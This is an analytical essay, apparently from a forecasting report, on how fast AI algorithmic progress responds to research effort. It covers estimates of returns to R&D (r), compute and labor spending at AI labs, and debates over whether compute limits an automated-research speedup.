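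The final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost an estimated $500 million in total, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work that did not directly produce a released model. The estimate for GPT-4.5 multiplies the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. The investor documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter of that year.

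This breakdown implies a larger share for compute than the 67% that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. If all of the remaining $4.5 billion counts as experiment compute and salaries are $700 million, compute's share is 87%. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for the two inputs, research effort then grows 3.5-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. The change is small because staff and compute were both growing quickly.

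OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on research and development compute as MiniMax or Z.ai, but final training runs were a minority of that spending at all three companies. The exact proportions are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs went to a single video model, Hailuo 02. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs from 23% to 12%, close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai. Denain and Wu also point out that these are shares of spending, not of computation. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, which leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does, so a dollar of experiment compute buys fewer completed operations than a dollar of training compute.

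To measure growth in computing power, forecasters often have to use worldwide figures. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip came into wide use. In September, Cunningham and colleagues had used an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold.

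Chip sales are only a rough guide to how much compute a leading AI company uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, so the leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world total if they take a larger share. Compute spending was growing an estimated fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You, November 2026). Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These totals include compute used to serve customers, so compute for experiments may have grown at a different rate.

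Spending also has to be adjusted for prices. If a company triples its compute budget while the price of computation falls by 30%, it gets 4.3 times as much computation. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while labor does not.

Estimates of staff growth are more consistent. In Epoch AI's data, total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and Whitfill and Wu found about the same for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. But these totals include salespeople, lawyers and engineers who maintain products. If a company hires mainly to sell its models, its research labor grows more slowly than its headcount.

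A newer input is the compute that runs AI systems as researchers and programmers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this to mean that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. It could have ended near 1% or near 100%, which would have very different effects on research effort. Using chips for coding also leaves less compute for experiments, so some of the gain in labor reduces the other input.

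### What the laboratories don't publish

Much of what a forecaster would need is confidential. In their September 2026 list of missing data, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for:

- the number of researchers, separated from engineers and broken down by seniority
- spending on experiment compute over time and by type of research
- spending on the compute that runs AI systems for research, for which they found no data at all
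- spending on data, for which estimates are minimal
- the training compute of individual models, which has been uncertain since 2024

The first three determine how fast research effort is growing and how much weight each input should have. The last affects A, because A is a residual and errors in the compute figures carry over into it.

The labor share of spending is also missing for the largest companies. When Epoch AI used press reports to break down Anthropic's 2025 spending, it could not separate staff costs from other expenses. Stock market listings have begun to help, as those of MiniMax and Z.ai showed. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has committed to about $800 billion of compute, but that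 total doesn't specify how much of the compute researchers will use for experiments.

### From growth rates to returns

These uncertainties matter because of what they do to r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and research effort both triple every year. Converting to continuous growth rates with natural logarithms gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

If A instead grows tenfold a year and effort still triples,

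r = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

Doubling research effort eventually doubles A if r is 1 and more than quadruples it if r is 2.1. The next table extends the calculation to the ends of Ho's range for A and to other growth rates for effort.

| Yearly growth of A | Effort grows 2.5-fold | Effort grows 3-fold | Effort grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
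| 50-fold | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The uncertainty about A affects r more than the uncertainty about effort does. Choosing between 2.5-fold and 4-fold growth in effort changes r by a factor of 1.5, while r varies by a factor of almost six across Ho's range for A.

Both growth rates should also cover the same years. Tenfold growth in A reflects recent gains in post-training, so dividing it by the growth of research effort in an earlier period would give a meaningless ratio. The formula requires steady growth in A, so if progress is still speeding up, the ratio understates r.

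These figures may also overstate r, because the calculation credits all of the growth in A to research effort. If some of that growth came from running a few older ideas at larger scale, or from copying other companies' models, research contributed less than the calculation assumes. Epoch AI expects the higher estimate of A to raise r substantially, but it also thinks existing estimates of r are probably drastic overestimates because they ignore the contribution of larger training runs.

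## Do ideas get harder to find as research effort grows?

In most of the fields economists have studied, technology improved at a steady percentage rate only because more and more people worked on improving it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in the American Economic Review in 2020. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 plant breeders raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 breeders to do the same, research productivity has halved. They count researchers by dividing research spending by what highly educated workers earn, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

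The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a growth rate of around 35% a year. Keeping up that pace by the end of the period took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year in research on seed yields and at a similar rate in research on cancer and heart disease. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

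The pattern has exceptions. Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that cotton and wheat yields kept growing for long periods on roughly constant research budgets. Clancy also considers the objection that researchers increasingly pursue goals the statistics don't measure, such as crops that survive drought. For this to explain the figures for chips, the share of semiconductor research aimed at packing in more transistors would have to have fallen from 100% in 1970 to 5% in 2015, which is hard to believe.

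Another dispute is over whether to measure research output by growth rates or by absolute gains. An OECD essay describes a case in which constant research effort added the same absolute amount to crop yields each year, while the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would count this as ideas getting harder to find, though their critics would not. Both sides agree about what happened, which corresponds to φ = 0 in the law of motion.

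Falling research productivity is also compatible with very different values of r. Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of about 5 for Moore's law, so each doubling of chip density required only about 15% more researchers than the last. For the US economy, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies an r of about 0.32, so each doubling of productivity requires almost nine times as many researchers. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but the chip industry could add the extra researchers it needed much more easily.

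### Estimates for software

Tamay Besiroglu applied a similar method to machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* As Clancy describes it, Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on a topic, and progress by scores on standard tests, using 56 measures for computer vision alone. Research effort in computer vision grew about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress. Results were similar for language processing and machine learning on graphs. But the scores also rose because researchers trained larger models, so they don't isolate the contribution of better algorithms.

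*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* reports that the average number of authors and citations per AI paper rose between 1983 and 2023, as one would expect if researchers had to master more earlier work before adding to it. This evidence is less direct, and it is weak because a field with growing budgets can also afford larger teams.

Erdil and colleagues estimated r itself for five kinds of software. Their best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers estimate how many rating points each update adds to its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into compute savings, treating about 99 points as equivalent to a doubling of compute. This gave them 255 observations of A between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers try out proposed changes.

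They then found the parameter values that made this history most probable, which were 0.39 for λ and 0.52 for φ. These give an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is below 1, but the standard error is too large to rule out a value above 1.

Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by the 23% annual growth in testing would have given a very different answer, 2.4. This shortcut is reliable when growth is steady, but Stockfish's growth wasn't. According to the fitted equation, 23% growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency, so progress at 55% would eventually have to slow. Simple estimates of r for language models use the same shortcut and could be wrong by as much.

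For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one data point each, an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject. Since one data point can't determine several parameters, they used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values and giving more weight to those that fit the data. Before they added any data, their 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37.5. In computer vision, the one data point narrowed it to between 0.8 and 2.4.

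| Domain | Data on progress | r | Uncertainty | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 255 observations, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubling every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers | Doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
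| Linear programming | Doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
| US economy | 66 yearly changes, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if λ is above 0 | 0.27 |

SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, measures how much practice the system needs rather than how much compute it uses.

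Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data, although the central estimates for the other four kinds of software are above 1. *GATE* instead uses a default of 1.25 to summarize the estimates across domains. Neither choice is clearly better, because computer vision is much closer than chess to the AI research that forecasters care about.

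### Short series and poor proxies

Some of these estimates rest on very little evidence. Erdil and colleagues derived the figure for SAT solvers by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a one-sentence claim in a paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. Their central estimates of λ are also above 1 in all four domains that have only one data point, and reach 2.1 for SAT solvers. Taken literally, a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that r is more reliable than λ and φ are separately.

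Counting authors also leaves out people who contributed from other fields. Ho and Whitfill, who extended the method to language models, give the example of residual connections, a network design feature that language models took from computer vision. A count of authors in language processing omits the people who developed it. A broader count often grows more slowly, especially when the field is new, which raises the estimate of r. If A triples in a year, r is 1.6 when a narrow count of researchers doubles, but 2.7 when a broader count grows by 50%.

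The most serious problem is that progress and effort usually rise together, which makes it hard to tell whether one causes the other. In the US economy data, their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues show that a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful sample for estimating λ and φ separately by 1 − ρ². Here that is about 0.05, so 66 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations. The data can't even rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on progress.

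This affects the main conclusion of Bloom and colleagues as well as the precise value of r. Suppose US productivity would have grown just as fast with the research staff of 1948. Hiring more researchers would still have lowered growth per researcher, but the decline would not show that ideas had become harder to find. That conclusion assumes that researchers' effort drives progress, which people with the insight-driven view of AI doubt.

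Stockfish provides better evidence that effort matters. A model with λ set to zero fits its history significantly worse (p = 0.004), and a model that included testing predicted the last fifth of the data slightly better than one without it. But developers may run more tests when the program seems easy to improve, so progress may partly drive effort. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

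### How much of the progress is due to researchers?

Even if research effort drives progress, researchers may deserve only part of the credit, because the compute available for their experiments grew too. Ho and Whitfill correct for this with their OpenAI figures, which as continuous growth rates are 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 for staff. They put the growth of A at 1.1, or threefold a year. Crediting all of the progress to staff would give a return of

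1.1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.3

Dividing instead by the growth of total research effort, with their weights of 0.67 on compute and 0.33 on labor, gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is the return to increasing researchers and compute together. If compute stays fixed and the Cobb-Douglas form holds, a 1% increase in researchers raises effort by only 0.33%. The return to labor alone is then

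0.33 × 0.96 ≈ 0.32

Doubling the staff would eventually make algorithms about 2.5 times as efficient with a return of 1.3, but only 25% more efficient with a return of 0.32.

The return to labor depends heavily on compute's share of research spending. It is 0.40 if the share is 59%, the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's figures, but only 0.12 if the share is 87%, as the fuller breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending implies. The overall r barely changes, falling from 0.99 to 0.89. Assuming faster algorithmic progress, with A growing tenfold a year, raises r to 2.0 and the return to labor to 0.66 at Ho and Whitfill's original weights.

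Ho and Whitfill also divide their author-based estimates for AI by three, which puts all of them below 1. The computer vision estimate, for example, falls from 1.4 to about 0.5. Dividing by three is right if the number of authors grows as fast as total research effort. If it grows only as fast as research labor, and compute grows faster, the correction should be larger. In the OpenAI figures, the correction is about fourfold, from 1.3 to 0.32. The chess estimate doesn't measure what additional developers would achieve without additional tests, because Fishtest counts experiments instead of people.

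Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives much higher figures. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's best guess for r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed. They start from Epoch AI's estimates, especially the 1.4 for computer vision. They add a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, which comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees.

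They then raise their estimate of r to account for two kinds of progress that training efficiency doesn't measure. Better post-training and faster ways of running models multiply the gains from better training, which they think could as much as double r. New capabilities might double it again. They stress that these informal adjustments are very uncertain.

The geometric midpoint of their range for r is 2, about twice Ho and Whitfill's 0.96. They also reduce r by half for fixed hardware, instead of two-thirds, so their return to research labor is 1, compared with Ho and Whitfill's 0.32. The difference in r accounts for more of this gap, and it comes from their assumption that researchers have produced a great deal of progress that the usual threefold growth in A leaves out. Epoch AI's later estimate of tenfold growth supports this assumption and raises Ho and Whitfill's r to 2.0. The remaining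 disagreement is about compute, and it leaves returns to labor of 1 and 0.66. This difference matters to forecasters because a return of about 1 is roughly where AI systems doing the research could keep accelerating their own progress on a fixed stock of chips.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why fixed hardware might not slow research much. Better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, but φ already includes this effect, so it doesn't justify a smaller reduction. They also suggest that laboratories could learn more from small experiments, which is a better reason because it would reduce how much compute the research needs. However, they acknowledge that researchers may have found easy gains each time more compute let them work at a new scale, and those gains would stop if hardware stayed fixed.

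These forecasts share much of their evidence. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that, like Eth and Davidson's paper, it draws heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, and the default in *GATE* comes from the same work. Agreement among the forecasts therefore adds little to the original evidence from a few author counts and one chess program.

### Steady progress and single ideas

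An r near 1 is compatible with steady past progress in AI even if ideas are getting harder to find. As with computer chips, growing research budgets would offset the growing difficulty, and progress would slow only if the budgets stopped growing.

r is also a poor guide to how important any single idea was, because it averages over all the discoveries in a period. If effort and A both triple every year for six years, A rises 729-fold and r is 1. That gain could come from about 660 improvements of 1% each, or from two breakthroughs that each made algorithms 27 times as efficient.

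Stockfish shows how much this can matter for a forecast. Erdil and colleagues tested their model on the last fifth of the data, and they deliberately included the neural-network jump of 2020 in the period used to fit it. Models fitted only to earlier data treated progress as almost free of jumps, so a forecaster using the same method in 2019 would have expected Stockfish to keep improving gradually. Even the model fitted to the whole history rarely produces a jump as large as the one in 2020 in simulations.

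## Can more researchers make up for too little compute?

Suppose a laboratory doubles its research staff but can't get any more chips, so each researcher has half as much compute for experiments. The new staff can still speed up progress by spending longer choosing which ideas to test, stopping unpromising runs early, and rewriting slow code so that each experiment takes fewer chip-hours. They can also test ideas on smaller models, but important improvements may not carry over to large ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls this question a key crux.

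Eventually these savings run out, and another researcher mostly makes the wait for chips longer. How soon that happens depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and research labor. Ho and Whitfill's weights for OpenAI are 0.67 on compute and 0.33 on labor. In a laboratory with those weights, doubling the staff raises research effort by 23% if σ is 0.7 (an estimate for manufacturing) and by 30% if σ is 2.6 (an estimate for AI companies). With a hundred times the staff, effort rises 2.2-fold in the first case and 20-fold in the second. σ therefore matters most to a company that can run thousands of AI researchers.

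### Two answers from one dataset

The estimate for AI companies comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and people as prices changed. They assumed that each company reaches its chosen level of research effort at the lowest cost. With a CES function, this implies

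ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. On a graph of compute per researcher against relative prices, with both on logarithmic scales, σ is the slope of the line. The method needs no measure of algorithmic progress.

The data consist of 27 firm-years between 2014 and 2024, each describing one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data provider PitchBook and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They calculated some wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and took the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They gave each company its own constant so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the slope. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

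They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. What counts in this version is the number of such experiments a company can afford, x · E/T, where T is training compute. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. The estimating equation becomes

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

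The only new term is training compute, but σ falls to −0.10, which makes near-frontier experiments and labor almost perfect complements.

An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Over several years, wages stay the same and the price of compute falls tenfold. A company increases its staff 2.5-fold and its experiment compute 1,000-fold, so compute per researcher rises 400-fold. Measured in raw compute, σ is ln 400 / ln 10, or 2.6. But the company's largest training runs also grow 1,000-fold, so a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much as before. The company can run the same number of these experiments as before, so the number per researcher falls 2.5-fold. Measured in near-frontier experiments, σ is ln 2.5 / ln 100, or 0.2.

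A company that minimizes its costs can't have a σ below zero. A negative σ would mean that when experiments become more expensive relative to researchers, the company switches to more experiments and fewer researchers. If that mix wasn't the cheapest before the price change, it can't be the cheapest afterward. The estimate of −0.10 is negative only because the data are noisy. Its standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 once Whitfill and Wu include their uncertainty about the underlying figures. With the larger error, the 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.7, so the result is compatible with anything from perfect complements to the degree of substitution found in manufacturing.

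### What the estimates rest on

The weakest part of the data is experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu's only source for it was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The 10% share that Denain and Wu give for OpenAI's final training runs implies a much higher ratio, closer to nine. The level of the ratio hardly matters, though, because an error that is the same for every company and year only changes the constant term.

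A ratio that changed over time would matter much more. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, apart from the fixed factor x. The near-frontier estimate therefore contains no information about how the number of experiments changed. Once the equation accounts for training compute, prices can explain only differences in headcount. The equation fits 98% of the variation in compute per researcher, but part of that close fit is automatic, because the experiment compute figures are the training compute figures divided by three. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

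In the invented example, suppose experiment compute had grown only 100-fold while the largest training runs grew 1,000-fold. Then σ would be 1.6 with raw compute and 0.7 with near-frontier experiments. Both estimates would be closer to 1, and the contradiction between them would be much smaller. No published data on experiment compute covers a long enough period to check whether something like this happened.

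The raw-compute estimate has a different problem: it may attribute to falling prices some chip purchases that companies would have made anyway. Between 2014 and 2024, AI companies learned that larger models performed better, and they would have bought more chips per researcher even if prices had stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, including training compute in the equation should have left σ unchanged. They also tried to isolate the effect of prices by using only the differences in relative prices that local wages predict, assuming that local wages don't otherwise affect how AI research works, but neither estimate of σ changed much.

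| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which implies that compute and labor are weak complements rather than substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onward, the period most like the present, has a standard error of about 0.65, which is too large to rule out a value below 1.

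The threshold affects whether AI systems that do the research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips, which is the question Whitfill and Wu set out to answer. In their model, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit when φ + λ > 1, or equivalently r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of λ counts, so the condition becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if φ > 1, which they find implausible.

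### The comparison with manufacturing

With so little evidence from AI itself, some forecasters use an estimate from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites a 2014 study in which the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research is similar, the essay argues, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency improved tenfold. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from the same economists' later work. At those values, with equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labor could raise research effort only twofold to fivefold.

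Epoch AI also observes that, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. It adds that programmers had already automated much of the coding in scientific research, through software libraries and later language models, without dramatically speeding up science. The growth rates are weak evidence about σ, because the two rates would also be similar if compute and researchers were good substitutes and companies bought a lot of both. The history of automation is more relevant, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it mainly concerns how research tasks complement one another. It also predates the coding agents of 2026. Epoch AI treats all of this as a reason for caution and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

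Tom Davidson answered the argument in a note for Forethought. He doubts that CES holds far outside the range economists have observed, and he notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't make much use of them until it redesigns its production line. Over decades, firms do redesign production, and Cobb-Douglas, which has a σ of 1, describes long-run growth well. Davidson thinks AI researchers who work very quickly could reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks, though they might also need to test new ways of working, which could take chips and time.

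He gives more weight to the different ways of improving AI. In a CES function with σ below 1, the scarcest input limits output. But research may offer several ways to make progress, and a laboratory needs only one that works. Its staff might extrapolate from tiny experiments, design much better ones, generate training data, or write software that lets an existing model use tools more effectively. As labor becomes abundant, they would move to whichever method uses the least compute. This argument is persuasive for the early stages of a large increase in labor. For later stages, it assumes that methods needing little compute will still produce progress, which is the point in dispute.

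Davidson also doubts that the ceilings could be so low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, he considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and any ceiling below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This estimate relies on intuitions about AI research instead of a measurement from another industry. Compute could still limit progress within his range, but only after labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that software progress would multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year without more hardware.

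### Which experiments are scarce?

Part of the disagreement is about whether a fixed stock of chips also fixes the number of experiments. Davidson argues that the number can keep growing, because better algorithms let each experiment use less compute. Counting these algorithmic gains would also change the estimate of σ based on raw compute. If A had risen 1,000-fold in the invented example, the effective price of compute would have fallen 10,000-fold and effective compute per researcher would have risen 400,000-fold, giving a σ of 1.4 instead of 2.6.

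Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms also benefit the largest models, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't increase in this way. Doubling efficiency makes each experiment twice as powerful, but it also doubles the scale the experiment has to match. Davidson replies that laboratories may be able to learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of their compute. He adds that over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

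World totals may be the wrong measure, though, since a leading company can take a growing share of the world's chips. By Denain and Wu's figures, the research and development compute that OpenAI didn't use for final training runs in 2024 was enough for about 900 experiments, each using 1% as much compute as all the final runs combined. If experiments of that size are close enough to the frontier to be informative, the company wasn't short of them, but if only full-sized runs are informative, it had enough compute for about nine.

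### Much slower researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, proposed a thought experiment against the view that limited compute puts a low ceiling on how much better researchers can speed up progress. He imagines a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but staffed by aliens whose brains run ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would presumably progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps at a tenth of the speed. If so, Greenblatt argues that a company whose researchers were ten times as fast as humans, and all as good as OpenAI's best, should progress perhaps ten times as fast as OpenAI, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers ran out exactly at the human level.

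A CES function can partly explain the coincidence. With equal weights and σ at 0.7, cutting labor to a tenth makes research 4.2 times slower, but multiplying labor by ten makes it only 2.4 times faster. The current level of labor is special in this calculation because companies choose how many chips to buy for the staff they have. The aliens would have more chips than they could use. Davidson similarly replied that the aliens wouldn't ask for more compute, whereas real researchers constantly do. He still considered the thought experiment probably the strongest argument against a near-frontier bottleneck, because even very slow researchers could use extra compute for automated searches or larger tests.

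Greenblatt's historical argument is harder to rebut if the input is raw compute. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labor by three or four. If the two were strong complements, cheaper chips should have reduced compute's share of research budgets, but OpenAI's compute spending has grown faster than its staff. Davidson accepted this as a reason to raise his estimate of σ for raw compute. If the input is near-frontier experiments, however, strong complementarity would lead to a rising compute share, because each experiment has become more expensive.

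### Replacing the CES function

CES also treats the two inputs symmetrically, so fixed labor limits the value of compute just as fixed compute limits the value of labor. Greenblatt suggested that an asymmetric function might fit better. More compute would always help, but labor could multiply the benefit only up to some maximum, perhaps because experiment design can only get so good. He noted the odd result that if a company kept increasing chips and researchers together, additional researchers would eventually be worth nothing.

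A forecaster could instead drop the combined measure of effort and give compute and labor separate exponents in the law of motion, with each input multiplied by some power of A. This makes explicit that better algorithms increase the value of both inputs. But the new equation multiplies powers of the inputs together, which is Cobb-Douglas again, so it assumes a σ of 1 and removes the ceiling without evidence that there isn't one.

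Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, replaces the ceiling set by chips with one set by how much research can usefully happen at once. In its simplest form,

usable effort = min(F, P)

F is still the effort that labor and compute can supply. P is the amount of work that people or AI systems can divide up, coordinate and recombine with existing tools. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner.

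In this model, doubling both researchers and chips may achieve nothing until P rises. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents would raise P, and developing that software is also research. If P grows as fast as F, the standard forecasts don't change. If P grows more slowly than F but faster than the technology as a whole, progress accelerates more gradually. If P grows more slowly than the technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate without causing continued acceleration. Trammell thinks P has seldom been the main constraint in the past, so little can be learned about it from historical data.

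### Experiments that could measure substitution

A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by deliberately varying the inputs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Random assignment would keep the best teams from systematically getting the most chips. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but only a company that can afford a frontier training run could test this at frontier scale.

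To estimate σ, the experiment would have to vary labor as well as compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider this too expensive with human teams and suggest using AI agents instead. A company could give some groups ten agents and others a thousand, with different compute budgets, and see whether extra agents help less when compute is scarce. The results might not apply to people, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. A thousand agents may therefore duplicate each other's work more than a thousand researchers would, and the experimenters could mistake the effect of that duplication for a shortage of compute.

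Trammell suggests a related test in which increasingly large groups of agents try to make NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. Comparing their progress over a fixed period would show when additional agents stop helping. The designers would have to separate the limits of adding agents from the effect of the problem getting harder, because a larger group also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

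The cheapest test Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both. Under Cobb-Douglas, the product of the first two speedups equals the third. A smaller product indicates complements and a larger one indicates substitutes. But doubling is too small a change to tell these cases apart. With OpenAI's weights and λ at 1, doubling both inputs doubles the pace, and the product of the separate speedups is 1.9 if σ is 0.7 and 2.1 if σ is 2.6. No manager could guess that precisely. If the survey asked about tenfold increases, the products would be about 6 and 20, compared with 10 under Cobb-Douglas. Managers might notice a difference of that size, though few have seen a tenfold change in one input alone.

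Results have been slow to arrive. In July, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, wrote that it was very difficult to run an experiment that accurately estimates how much AI helps researchers, which is a simpler question than how labor and compute substitute for each other. In September, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, could list only the pair of estimates from the 27 firm-years as existing evidence on substitution, and they called them inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October, models when AI labor can replace human labor and leaves the other roles of compute in research to future work.

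## How much compute does it take to find a better algorithm?

In the law of motion, compute improves algorithms only through experiments. It can also help in two other ways. If an idea saves more compute in larger training runs, it becomes more valuable as training compute grows, even years after its discovery. And researchers who expect larger runs will look for methods that suit those runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips could keep testing ideas, but its existing ideas would stop gaining value from scale, and its researchers would have reason to work on different problems.

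### Ideas that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. They trained small models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each model needed to reach the same error. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training) and the method of representing word order. Most of the newer versions of these components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

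The savings also overlapped. A modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older network design that the Transformer began to replace in 2017, although multiplying the separate gains between the two predicts a 21.7-fold improvement. Other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time bring the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

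Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared their loss, a measure of error at predicting text. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to get within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

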